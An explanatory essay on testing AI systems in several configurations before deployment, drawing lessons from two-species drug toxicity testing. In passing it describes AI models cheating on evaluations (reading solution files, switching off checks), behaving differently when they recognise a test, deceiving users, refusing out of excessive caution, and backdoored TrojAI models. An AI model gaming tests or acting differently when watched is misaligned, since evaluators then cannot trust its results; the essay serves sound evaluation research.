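# Testing AI systems in more than one configuration before deployment

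## What a test configuration is and how a single one can mislead

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI system before its developer releases it. Testers give the system tasks or place it in staged situations, record what it does, and score the results. Because large language models can now write software, browse the web and carry out long jobs on a computer, much of this testing concerns serious harm. For example, testers check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it would deceive the people it works for.

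Developers do much of the testing themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained in it that the model's capabilities had grown so much that it would not make the model generally available, and would instead give it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Governments also test models. The UK has its AI Security Institute, and the US has CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, its standards agency. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By November the centre had a new name, no permanent leader and no new public reports, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff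 at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, test models as well. Anthropic cited METR's findings alongside its own in the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that companies' safety policies typically call for evaluation during training, just before release and after release. Testing after release makes sense because a system can change while the model inside it stays the same. For example, the developer might add web search, or an outsider might publish better software for running the model as an agent. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave both as reasons to test again.

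The results inform the decision whether to release the model, restrict it, add protections, or test further. The AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme that starts with a few days of light automated tests. Slower work follows only if those tests turn up something concerning or surprising. This work can take several weeks and involves hand-tuned prompts, expert attackers and sometimes trials with human participants. The institute listed as an open question how often the light tests would miss something. Under such a scheme, if the light tests miss a dangerous ability, the deeper tests that might have found it never start.

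### The parts of a configuration

A test configuration is everything the evaluator fixes when running a test.

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Model version | Which trained model, at which settings, on whose servers |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and decides when it stops |
| Prompts | The wording of the task and of any standing instructions |
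| Tools | What the model can call on, such as a command line or a web search |
| Compute budget | How much text, time and reasoning the model may use, and how many attempts it gets |
| Safeguards | Whether the developer's protections against misuse are on, weakened or off |
| Environment | The machine, files and network on which the model acts |
| Grader | The rule, second model or person that turns the record into a score |

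The provider is part of a test configuration, because the company that serves a model may run a compressed copy of it or cut off long inputs. Two providers can then sell materially different abilities under one name. For that reason, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of ten government members, recommends that evaluators document the provider along with the prompts, the reasoning effort and the state of the safeguards. Even multiple-choice tests can be run differently. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, compared four popular software libraries and found that each put the same science questions to the model in different words. NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released for comment in early 2026, still described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning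 to emerge.

The meaning of "configuration" also varies. *SQBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents at work, uses the word to mean only the base model and the settings used to call it, so one model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two configurations. The wider sense in the table also includes the scaffold and the grader. Following a single task through a test shows why they belong there.

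Take an invented task. The model must break into a practice computer and bring back a secret line of text, the flag. (The UK institute uses puzzles of this form extensively, partly because a program can score them.) Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent works through a job, and a hacking test can run on much the same loop:

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the machine and its permissions, and finally the task.
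2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model. The model replies either with a final message or with a request to use a tool, for instance to scan the target for open connections.
3. If the model requested a tool, the scaffold runs the command in the environment and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
4. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop continues until the model writes a final message or the budget runs out.
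5. The grader looks for the flag.

The prompt grows with every round, but a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

Now suppose the model scores zero on the task. It may not know how to attack that kind of server. It may have found the password in round 12, but the scaffold dropped that line when it shortened the conversation in round 40. The budget may have run out two commands too early, or a safeguard may have blocked the task at the start. The model may also have found the flag but added a full stop when the grader required an exact match. Only the first of these explanations is about what the model can do.

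Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point, that whoever tests an agent is "evaluating the harness and the model working together". Harness is another word for scaffold. An *evaluation* harness is separate software that hands out the tasks, records the runs and adds up the grades.

### Can it, and will it?

Tests of ability (usually called "capability" by researchers) measure whether a system can do something, and tests of behaviour ("propensity") measure whether it tends to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". A model can have an ability and never use it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon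 but refrains.

A single score can mix a model's ability with its tendencies. A model that refuses a hacking task gets the same zero as a model that cannot hack. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes the wider point that a system may do badly because a tendency distorts its decisions, not because it lacks ability. Excessive caution would be one example.

Tests of dangerous abilities and tests of behaviour call for nearly opposite setups. To measure a dangerous ability, evaluators try to bring out what the model can do through better prompts, better tools, more attempts and sometimes further training, a process called elicitation. One genuine success shows that the ability exists, while even forty failures in a poor setup are only weak evidence that it doesn't. Elicitation can ruin a test of behaviour, which should measure how often the behaviour appears under conditions like those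 of real use. If the prompt tells the model to reach its goal by any means and the model then lies, the evaluator learns something about how it follows instructions but little about how it treats an ordinary customer. Test awareness also makes behaviour harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

The difference between configurations is clearest with safeguards. NIST reported that developers frequently give the American centre models with protections reduced or removed. Testing such a version shows what the underlying model could do for an attacker who got past the protections, but not what the public will encounter. Sometimes both versions are products. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the models' system card, reports that the two are the same model, except that Fable has added classifiers, which are programs that screen for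 misuse. A test result for one applies to the other only to the extent that the classifiers don't affect what was tested.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A "failure" of the system here means a dangerous ability or an unsafe behaviour that would change the decision to deploy it. In a test of a dangerous ability such as hacking, the model's success at the task is therefore evidence of a system failure.

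One of the two ways a test can go wrong is a missed failure, which is a failure that the system has but the test did not show. The lost password and the stray full stop above would both cause one. Real cases are just as minor. Anthropic describes a grader that required 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong, and a task that didn't say where to save a file even though the grader checked one particular place. These errors can't be seen in the total score, so someone has to read the transcripts to find them.

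A false alarm is a failure that appears in a test but not in the conditions that matter. Loopholes cause many false alarms. A model may look up the answers online, switch off the checks it was supposed to satisfy, or find a solution file left on the test machine, all of which NAAIMES lists as common problems. If a model solves a hacking task by reading the solution file, the result is a false alarm about hacking, but it may also be a valid warning about cheating. Overfitting is another cause. If evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks they later report, the score will overstate the model's ability, so the AI Security Institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

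The two errors have different consequences. A false alarm leads a developer to spend time on checks or hold back a product that was safe enough, while a missed failure means a dangerous system is released with a clean test record. Such a record is limited evidence of safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement on research needs, judged that tests in general could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

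### Two setups, ten tasks

Suppose an evaluator tests one model on ten dangerous tasks. In setup A, which has a simple scaffold and a small budget, the model passes tasks 3 and 7. In setup B, which has a richer scaffold and more time, it passes tasks 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9. The evaluator would report two passes using only setup A and five using only setup B, but the model passes six different tasks across the two setups, with only task 3 passed in both.

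The second setup may have found four new dangers, but the difference could also be chance, because model outputs vary from run to run and each task got only one attempt per setup. If the model solves each of those six tasks half the time in either setup, and never solves the other four, then the setups don't differ in any way that matters. Even so, about one time in thirteen, one of the two runs would show two passes or fewer and the other five or more. Two runs together would turn up 4.5 solved tasks on average, against 3 for a single run, even if both runs used setup A. A fair trial of a second setup therefore compares it with a second run of the first. Without that comparison, any extra testing looks useful, because more runs can add to the combined list of passes but never shorten it.

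If the evaluator repeats everything and the pattern holds, tasks 1, 4, 8 and 9 show that setup A was too weak, and the remedy might simply be to drop A and use B from then on. The model solved task 7 only in setup A, perhaps because the extra tools and instructions in B complicated a simple problem. That would be an interaction, an effect that depends on the combination of task and setup. If such cases are common, no single setup will be best for every task, but if they are rare, most of the money for a second setup would be better spent on improving the first. The model may instead have passed task 7 through a loophole that existed only in setup A, in which case the extra setup has added a false alarm.

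Anthropic compares the ways of checking an agent, from automated tests to human review, to slices of Swiss cheese, where the next slice can stop a problem that slips through a hole in the first. This works if the holes are in different places. Testers need to find out whether that is true of two configurations of an AI test, since the second may find something new, repeat the first, or only add noise.

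### Three meanings of diversity

People who call for more diverse testing can mean different things. The ten-task example varied the setup and kept the same model, with the aim of learning more about one system. This is the closest parallel to drug safety testing, where regulators have long asked for tests of the same compound in two animal species.

Running the same test on other models differs from testing one model in several configurations. The other models might come from another model family, which is one developer's line of models that share much of their training, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. A GPT model's score doesn't measure what Claude can do, but it gives a baseline, which the AI Security Institute considers essential for interpreting a result, and it can expose a faulty test. When a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before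 the model. A fault in the task becomes less likely if a rival model solves it fairly.

Other models can also do the testing. One may play the customer in a long conversation or probe the system for bad behaviour, and another may grade the transcript. NAAIMES suggests using several such judges, measuring how far they agree, and checking them against human graders. Using several judges guards against a weakness that remains when only the setup and the model are varied. If the only judge cannot recognise a politely worded deception, it will miss that deception in every setup and model, however many are tested.

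## What drug testing in two animal species has shown

Before people take a new drug, its developer normally gives it to animals at rising doses for weeks or months and then examines their organs for damage. International guidance recommends doing this in two species. Some drugs that passed went on to harm people in trials, so toxicologists could later count which species had shown warning signs. Their counts show what a second test added in practice, which the ten invented tasks could not.

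### The rule and its reasons

The guidance comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. Its guideline M3(R2) applies mainly to small molecules, the chemically made drugs found in most tablets. The guideline recommends that companies test repeated doses in two mammalian species, including one non-rodent, for at least as long as the human trial will last, up to a set maximum. Most companies choose the rat and either the dog or a monkey. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the guideline as *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* and marks it as nonbinding, but a company that leaves out a species risks a delay if the regulator disagrees.

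Companies test drugs in a second species because they can't be sure how any one animal will differ from people. *Scientific Opinion on waiving of the dog studies in the regulatory process* (2026), a European review of pesticide testing, gives the same reason for testing pesticides in a second species. It adds that no common laboratory animal fully represents the human population.

Biological drugs, which are large molecules such as antibodies, have their own guideline, S6(R1). Many of them act on a single human target. If an animal lacks that target, the drug may have no effect in it, so finding no harm is weak evidence that the drug is safe for people. S6(R1) therefore limits testing to "relevant" species, meaning those in which the drug is active. Companies normally test in two relevant species, but one is enough if only one exists. If short studies in two species give similar results,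 a company can usually run the long studies in just one, which is a simple form of testing in stages.

The two guidelines lead companies to test small molecules and antibodies very differently. *Opportunities for use of one species for longer-term toxicology testing* (Prior, Baldrick and colleagues, 2020) reports data on 172 drug candidates from 18 companies. The companies tested 97% of the small molecules in two species but only 30% of the antibodies. They tested most of the other antibodies only in monkeys.

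### Three drugs that got through

Thalidomide went on sale in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* recounts that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until the ban in November 1961. By then it had caused an estimated 10,000 cases of missing or shortened limbs in babies. According to *Beyond Body Weight* (2026), a review of how developers extrapolate from animals to people, the rodents in the original tests were largely resistant to this effect, while rabbits and primates are sensitive to it. The disaster led to guidelines that call for tests of reproductive harm in two species. Tests in rabbits could have revealed the harm only if researchers had dosed the animals during pregnancy, so the conditions of the test mattered as well as the species.

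TGN1412 was an antibody meant for autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. Its developers gave monkeys up to 500 times the planned human dose and saw no harm. In 2006 six healthy volunteers received it, and within minutes all six had a severe immune reaction that caused multiple organ failure. FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) attributes the reaction to the antibody's target, which works differently in monkeys and people. Researchers then developed tests that use human blood and immune cells. FDA presents these tests as able to predict such reactions, but according to the title of the study it cites for the episode, the whole-blood versions predicted this one poorly.

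The drug BIA 10-2474 went on to a human trial after its developer had tested it in four species (mice, rats, dogs and monkeys). In that trial, held in France in 2016, one volunteer died and others suffered neurological injuries. Four years later, Prior and colleagues wrote that the reasons were still not fully understood.

The thalidomide case supports testing in an additional species, while TGN1412 supports adding a different kind of test. BIA 10-2474 shows that tests in four species can all miss the same harm. Cases like these are too few to show how often testing in a second species helps. They are also unusual. Prior and colleagues cite a rate of between zero and 0.31% of participants having serious adverse events in first-stage trials of new drugs.

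### What the second species added

The best-known count is in *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000). Twelve drug companies searched their records for drugs that had caused significant harm in human trials. A harm counted if it ended the drug's development, limited the dose, required doctors to monitor drug levels or narrowed the group of patients who could take it. The companies found 221 harms from 150 drugs. Their staff then checked the animal studies for damage to the same organ system, a match that toxicologists call concordance.

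| Where the animal studies had shown the harm | Share of human harms |
|---|---|
| In both a rodent and a non-rodent | 36% |
| In the non-rodent only | 27% |
| In the rodent only | 7% |
| In neither | 30% |

Tests in non-rodents, mostly dogs, caught 63% of the harms. Tests in rodents, mostly rats, caught 43%, and the two together caught 70%. The second species therefore added less when the first had already caught more of the harms. Adding non-rodent tests to rodent tests raised the share caught by 27 percentage points, but adding rodent tests to non-rodent tests raised it by only 7.

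The combined figure is also lower than the two separate rates might suggest. Non-rodents missed 37% of the harms and rodents missed 57%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 21% of the harms (37% of 57%), and the pair would have caught 79%. The actual figure was nine points lower, a difference of about 20 of the 221 harms. Rodents caught 43% of all harms but only 19% of those that non-rodents missed (7 out of every 37). Anyone who assumed independence and used the overlap to estimate the share that both had missed would have got about 5% instead of 30%.

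The misses overlap because some harms are hard to see in any animal. The survey's breakdown by organ system shows which ones. These are numbers of cases for the six most common kinds of harm:

| Human harm | Both | Non-rodent only | Rodent only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | 17 | 11 | 3 | 13 |
| Digestive system | 18 | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| Heart and circulation | 12 | 16 | 1 | 5 |
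| Liver | 8 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Skin | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Blood | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Either species alone would have been enough to detect harms to the blood. Non-rodents caught 16 harms to the heart and circulation that rodents missed, while rodents caught one that non-rodents missed. Both species missed most skin reactions, largely because standard animal studies rarely included a test for allergic reactions. Adding a second species left the same gap. Special tests in guinea pigs predicted skin reactions to light well. Some other harms, such as headaches and dizziness, couldn't be detected because animals can't report them.

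Higher doses would probably not have revealed the harms that went undetected in animals. Where animal studies had not shown a harm, about nine in ten had already used doses toxic enough to limit any further increase. Longer studies also seem unlikely to have helped. Of the harms that appeared in animals, 94% did so within a month, and for 73% of the harms that did not appear, at least one study had run for two months or more.

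The survey can't separate the effect of adding a second species from the effect of testing again. As the ten-task example showed, repeating the same test can reveal something new by chance. A second rat study might have produced some of the 27 points, but Olson and colleagues had no such study to compare with.

The method also made it easier to find matches between animals and people. Company staff already knew what had happened to people when they searched the animal records, and they could accept loose matches. Experts who reviewed the data had to assume that diarrhoea in an animal might count as a match for nausea in a person.

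The survey's largest limitation is its choice of drugs. Every drug in the sample had harmed somebody, so the survey couldn't measure false alarms. A species that showed damage in every organ for every drug would have scored 100%, even though it would be useless for prediction. The sample also excluded drugs that never reached people because they looked too dangerous in animals, so it missed much of the good that animal testing may have done. Olson and colleagues acknowledged these limits and wrote that they had measured concordance, not how well animal data predict human harm. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* (2009) quotes two defenders of animal research who nevertheless took the study as proof of "significant predictive power".

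### How much a clean result is worth

To measure false alarms, researchers need drugs that turned out to be harmless as well as drugs that did not. Monticello and colleagues (2017), in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, assembled 182 drugs with both animal data and results from first-stage human trials, and compared them organ system by organ system. They reported four figures:

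- Sensitivity was 48%: when people suffered a harm, the animals had shown it about half the time.
- Specificity was 84%: when people suffered no harm, the animals had usually shown none either.
- The positive predictive value was 43%: when animals showed a harm, people went on to suffer it in fewer than half of cases.
- The negative predictive value was 86%: when animals showed no harm, people usually had none.

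Sensitivity here is far below the 70% in the older survey, but the two studies counted different things. One counted only serious harms, from any stage of human trials, and the other counted clinical observations from the first stage.

Monticello and colleagues concluded that a clean animal result "strongly predicts a similar outcome in the clinic", but the 86% depends heavily on how common harm was in the first place. The four figures together imply that people suffered harm in about 20% of cases, or 200 in every 1,000. Animal tests would detect 96 of those 200 harms and miss 104. Among the 800 harmless cases, they would raise 128 false alarms and find nothing in 672. A clean animal result would therefore be right in 672 of 776 cases, which is close to the published 86%. By comparison, guessing "no harm" every time, without any animal tests, would be right in 80% of cases.

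A clean result raised the chance of safety from 80% to about 86%. A warning raised the chance of harm by more, from 20% to 43%.

Animal tests predicted harm in people more reliably when the rodent and the non-rodent agreed, whether both showed damage in the same organ or neither showed any. Litchfield (1962), summarised by Olson and colleagues, had found a similar pattern much earlier by comparing six drugs in rats, dogs and people. Effects seen in both rats and dogs appeared in people about 70% of the time. Effects seen only in rats rarely appeared in people, and effects seen only in dogs did so only slightly more often.

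Critics of animal testing argue mainly that a clean result is weak evidence that a drug is safe. *Predicting Human Drug Toxicity and Safety via Animal Tests* (Bailey, Thew and Balls, 2015) used public data on about 3,000 drugs to calculate likelihood ratios. For a clean result, the likelihood ratio is the factor by which it raises the odds that the drug is harmless in another species. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Between pairs of animal species, the typical ratio for a clean result lay between 1.04 and 1.94. From animals to people, it ranged from 1.02 for monkeys to 1.82 for rats. Bailey and colleagues argued that if a clean result in one animal is such weak evidence about other animals, it is unlikely to be strong evidence about people. This matters because drugs move on to human trials on the basis of clean results.

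Findings of harm carried over better between species in their data. Harm in one species typically raised the odds of harm in another by a factor of 6 or more, though the factor varied widely between kinds of harm. The rat and the mouse agreed most closely, with factors of about 40 to 50, which supports the ICH rule that one of the two species should not be a rodent.

The two sides' numbers are closer than their conclusions. In the industry figures, dividing the specificity (84%) by the share of harms that the animals missed (52%) gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which is inside the range that Bailey and colleagues reported. The two sides disagree about which comparison matters. A company about to dose its first volunteer wants to know the total chance of harm, which is fairly low after a clean result, while someone deciding whether the animal study was worth doing wants to know how much it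 changed that chance. *Six decades of evidence* (2026), part of a recent round of the same dispute, also notes that these measures answer different questions.

One weakness of the likelihood ratio is that, for a clean result, it can't exceed 1 divided by the share of harms missed, so a test has to catch at least 90% of harms before the ratio can reach 10. When Bailey and colleagues compared dogs with dogs, after adding a small artificial error, the ratio for a clean result was only 6.6. Using public databases also lowers the ratio, because a missing entry may mean only that nobody looked for the effect or reported it.

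Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Bailey and Thew worked for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal experiments and whose associated trust funded their study. The industry database belongs to the IQ Consortium, an association of drug companies. According to IQ Consortium's *DruSafe Leadership Group*, its preclinical safety group aims to influence regulation worldwide and speed up the delivery of medicines. It is therefore useful that two scientists at the drug company Johnson & Johnson have since confirmed the critics' main number. In *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, Liu and Fan (2026) analysed 7,565 drugs and found that for broad classes of harm, most of the ratios for a clean result were close to 1. Warnings of some specific harms, such as a shortage of white blood cells, carried over well to humans,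 while warnings of fatigue did not. Liu and Fan want companies to choose species and studies accordingly, and didn't conclude that they should abandon animal tests.

### Could companies drop a species?

If the two species overlap so much, one might be enough. Prior and colleagues examined this in two ways. First, they asked companies whether, in hindsight, they could have made the same decisions from one species. The companies said they could have for 81 of 122 drug candidates, but the species was not always the same. Among the small molecules, they named the rodent 25 times and the non-rodent 31 times, so they often needed to test both species to find out which one would have been enough.

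The second approach was a blinded exercise. Panels of toxicologists looked at the results of short studies in two species for 35 drug candidates, without seeing the longer studies that followed. For each candidate they decided whether the long studies could have used a single species, and which one. Then they saw the long-study results for both. The panels had chosen to drop a species for 22 candidates:

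| Type of drug | Panels dropped a species | The dropped species later showed something new |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 14 | 5 |
| Antibodies and synthetic peptides | 8 | 0 |

These numbers are small. If the dropped species would have shown something new for three in ten of the antibodies and peptides, eight cases in a row with nothing new would still occur about 6% of the time. The panels were also sometimes too cautious. They kept both species for 13 candidates, but for five of these the long studies showed new effects in only one species or in neither.

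The five missed findings among the small molecules are new findings in animals and may not predict harm in people. One was an inflammation of the arteries that occurs in dogs and may not apply to humans. For another drug, the new effect may have been an exaggerated form of what the drug was meant to do, which doctors could watch for. Others are harder to dismiss, such as damage to the male reproductive organs in dogs when the panel had chosen to continue with rats. All five drugs were still in development at the time of the survey, so the findings had not stopped any of them. Prior and colleagues had no human safety data to check whether the findings in the second species applied to people. Their exercise shows how often testing in a second species produced new information, while the 27 and 7 points in the older survey count harms that people suffered.

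Regulators have since begun to ask for less animal testing, though mainly for biological drugs. In December 2025, FDA issued draft guidance under which companies can skip six-month monkey studies of antibodies if they combine a three-month study with an assessment of other evidence. In some cases, they need no monkey studies. The agency plans to extend the approach to other drugs, including small molecules. For now, FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, a public table of accepted ways to reduce testing, still lists a rodent and a non-rodent for the long studies of small molecules. For biological drugs, it lists one species as acceptable if short studies in two showed no differences.

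Part of FDA's case for change is weaker than it looks. The agency points out that over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval, a figure from a review that Bailey co-wrote. Many of those drugs failed because they didn't work, so the figure is weak evidence about safety testing.

Small molecules are the harder case, and evidence on them is still incomplete. The NC3Rs, a British national centre that works to replace, refine and reduce the use of animals in research, led the survey by Prior and colleagues. In 2023 it set up a group of 42 organisations to study long-term tests of small molecules, according to its *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies*. The group is collecting data on how often long studies reveal something new, and in which species. By July 2026 the centre had presented new evidence in favour of using a single species in these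 studies, according to its *Tox News* (2026), but this will have to be weighed against the 5 cases in 14.

### What carries over to AI

Writers on AI have compared the drug and AI industries before. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, for example, estimates that drug developers spend 50–90% of their research budgets on quality and safety, while AI companies spend only a few per cent. The narrower comparison between testing in a second species and testing in a second configuration appears to be new, so it depends on the evidence above.

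A second test looks most valuable when the first one is weak, in AI evaluation as in animal testing. A company that started with the rat gained 27 points by adding the dog, but most of that gain was available from the dog alone. An evaluator who starts with a poor scaffold and adds a good one will likewise find many more failures. Before running two configurations, it makes sense to ask how well the better one would do by itself.

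Two tests that miss the same problems also add less than their separate success rates suggest. Studies in both rats and dogs missed skin allergies because they did not test for them. Tests of two AI configurations can likewise miss the same problem if they share a grader that fails to detect it. Catching such problems takes a different kind of measurement.

The rule for biological drugs also has a close parallel in AI testing. Testing an antibody in an animal that lacks the antibody's target provides very little information, and a hacking test is equally uninformative if the model's tools are broken or a safeguard blocks the task at the start. Adding such a configuration produces a second clean result but gives the evaluator no more reason to believe that the system is safe.

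Drug testing uses an animal in place of a person, whereas an AI test usually runs the actual model under conditions that imitate real use. A positive result in a test of ability is therefore much stronger evidence than a sign of harm in an animal. A drug that damages a rat's liver may or may not harm people, but a model that genuinely succeeds at a hacking task has shown that it can do it. The 43% positive predictive value has no direct counterpart in tests of ability.

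Tests of behaviour are closer to animal testing, because their results mean little unless the test conditions resemble real use. AI systems may also detect that they are being tested, a problem toxicologists don't face.

Some AI tests do use stand-ins, such as models that researchers build with a known hidden flaw to check whether a detection method can find it. *Testbed evals* recommends varying such models in every respect that is irrelevant to the comparison they are meant to support. It gives the example of TrojAI, a set of models with hidden trigger patterns. Most of the planted patterns happened to be simple, so one method did well by searching for simple patterns. Choosing these models raises much the same problem as choosing species for drug tests.

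A clean test result has a different weakness in each field. A drug company sells the same molecule it tested in animals, but an AI system can change after release. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* pointed out that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist on release day.

AI evaluators can investigate why two configurations gave different results more easily than toxicologists can investigate why two species reacted differently. They can change the scaffold and leave everything else alone, or run the same configuration fifty times to see how much the results vary by chance. But they usually lack a systematic record of the harms that appeared once people were exposed, which the drug data includes. Without one, they can count the new failures found by testing a second configuration, as the blinded exercise did with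 animals, but they can't easily tell how many of those failures would have mattered in use.

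## Deciding what the result must show

Whether a missed failure matters depends on how the result will be used. A company about to sell a chatbot and a government worried about hackers may read the same score but need it to support different claims. An evaluator who first decides which claim the result must support can work out which configurations to test and which differences between them matter.

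### Four claims

The simplest claim is that a product is safe as sold. The company has already chosen the configuration, so the evaluator copies what customers get, including the standing instructions, the search tool and the safeguards, and repeats the tasks often enough that chance is unlikely to explain the results. A failure in a configuration that no customer can reach doesn't count against this claim.

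A buyer who plans to build software around a model needs to know which of two models is more capable, whatever the scaffold. A test in one scaffold can't show this, because that scaffold may happen to suit one of the models. The evaluator has to run both models in several scaffolds and check whether the same one scores higher each time. If a poor scaffold lowers both scores by twenty points, their ranking stays the same.

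If the concern is misuse, the result must show that no realistic user could get a dangerous ability out of the system. This depends on the system's best result in any configuration such a user could reach, which an average over configurations would hide. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that evaluators can give themselves an advantage over attackers by using a version of the model without safety training and training it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If attackers are unlikely to do better than that, an evaluation that finds no dangerous ability is evidence that they couldn't get one either. Barnett and Thiergart thought it much harder to rule out harm that a model might cause on its own, because evaluators would then have to find the limit of its abilities, and nobody knows how to show that they have found it.

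"Realistic" needs a description too. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has one, though it was written to protect models from theft. It describes outside attackers as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. An evaluator could set the budget of a misuse test in the same way.

Finally, a developer may claim that a system behaves acceptably across the ways people will use it. To test this claim, the evaluator samples those uses, which might differ in language, conversation length, tools or type of customer. The evaluator looks at how often the system misbehaves, both overall and in the use where it does worst.

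The same variation can be the main result for one of these claims and something to average out for another. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six companies' models voting questions about ten American states, in English and in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, with drops ranging from 7 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to about 24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This decline is the main result for a claim about the range of use, because it means Spanish-speaking voters get worse answers. But the models ranked in almost the same order in both languages, with GPT-5.5 first and Meta's Muse Spark last. Someone who only wants a ranking could average over the two languages and lose little, though the researchers asked each question only once and the bottom four models were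 within five points of each other in English.

### Safeguards on and off

The difference between the claims is clearer when a system has safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether its models could plan and carry out a multi-step political influence operation on their own. With safeguards and safety training, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 each completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

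A test of whether the product is safe as sold should measure the model's refusals. Refusals interfere with testing the claim about misuse, because an attacker might defeat the protections. They would also distort a ranking of abilities, since a less capable model could rank higher just by refusing less often.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish both results. ("Mitigations" here are safety training and filters.) They work through the four possible combinations:

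| | The protected version refuses dangerous requests | The protected version complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found without protections | Probably safe to sell, and even to publish for anyone to download | May be safe now, but the company needs better protections before it releases an abler model |
| Dangerous ability found without protections | May be safe on the company's own servers, if it guards against theft and tampering | Not ready for any release |

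In their own trial, two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, both scored 70–75% on about 400 multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry. On 39 openly dangerous requests, however, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 only 10–15% of the time. The ability scores alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

The trial is more an illustration than a measurement. Bowen and colleagues had no access to unprotected models, so they relied on multiple-choice questions that the protected models rarely refused, and answering such questions is very different from helping somebody make a weapon. The verdicts also depend on what score counts as too high. GPT-4o needed stronger protections before any release if 60% on the chemistry questions is too high, but all four models in the trial might have been fit to release if 80% is acceptable.

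An evaluator also has to check that the safeguards are actually off in the configuration meant to lack them. Meta reported some security tests of its Llama 3.1 models "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues noticed that the models still refused requests. Counting refusals before interpreting the score would keep an evaluator from mistaking them for a lack of ability.

One objection to reporting both results is that a company needs only one good argument for safety. If the unprotected model can't do anything dangerous, it hardly matters whether the protected one refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates show whether the protections will be good enough for the next, more capable model. That is a sound reason to test the protected model, but it accepts the objection for the current model. Refusals alone are a weaker argument for safety, because they show only that the attacks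 the testers tried didn't work, and people keep inventing new ones. A company that relies on refusals therefore also needs to test the unprotected model, to learn how much harm would follow if the protections failed.

A company that makes an unprotected version just for testing also creates something worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues think tight security can deal with this risk, which seems reasonable for a large developer that already guards its models.

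### The chatbots and the voters

In November 2026, a public dispute arose over the state of a chatbot's safeguards. NPR, the American public radio network, reported on a study of how seven chatbots answered voters' questions before the midterm elections. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, ran the study for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report, 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

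Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface that lets other companies' programs call the model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them similar.

The study was about what voters see, so its findings had to apply to the products as sold, and Anthropic's objection was fair in principle. Claude.ai adds standing instructions on political neutrality to every conversation, which the bare model lacks, and shows people who ask about registration or polling places a banner pointing to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service. But the objection identifies a possible source of error without evidence that it affected the results. Instructions about neutrality might not correct a wrong registration deadline. The banner might help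 the voter even if the answer stayed wrong, and someone comparing only the text would then call the two versions "comparable" and miss a difference that matters.

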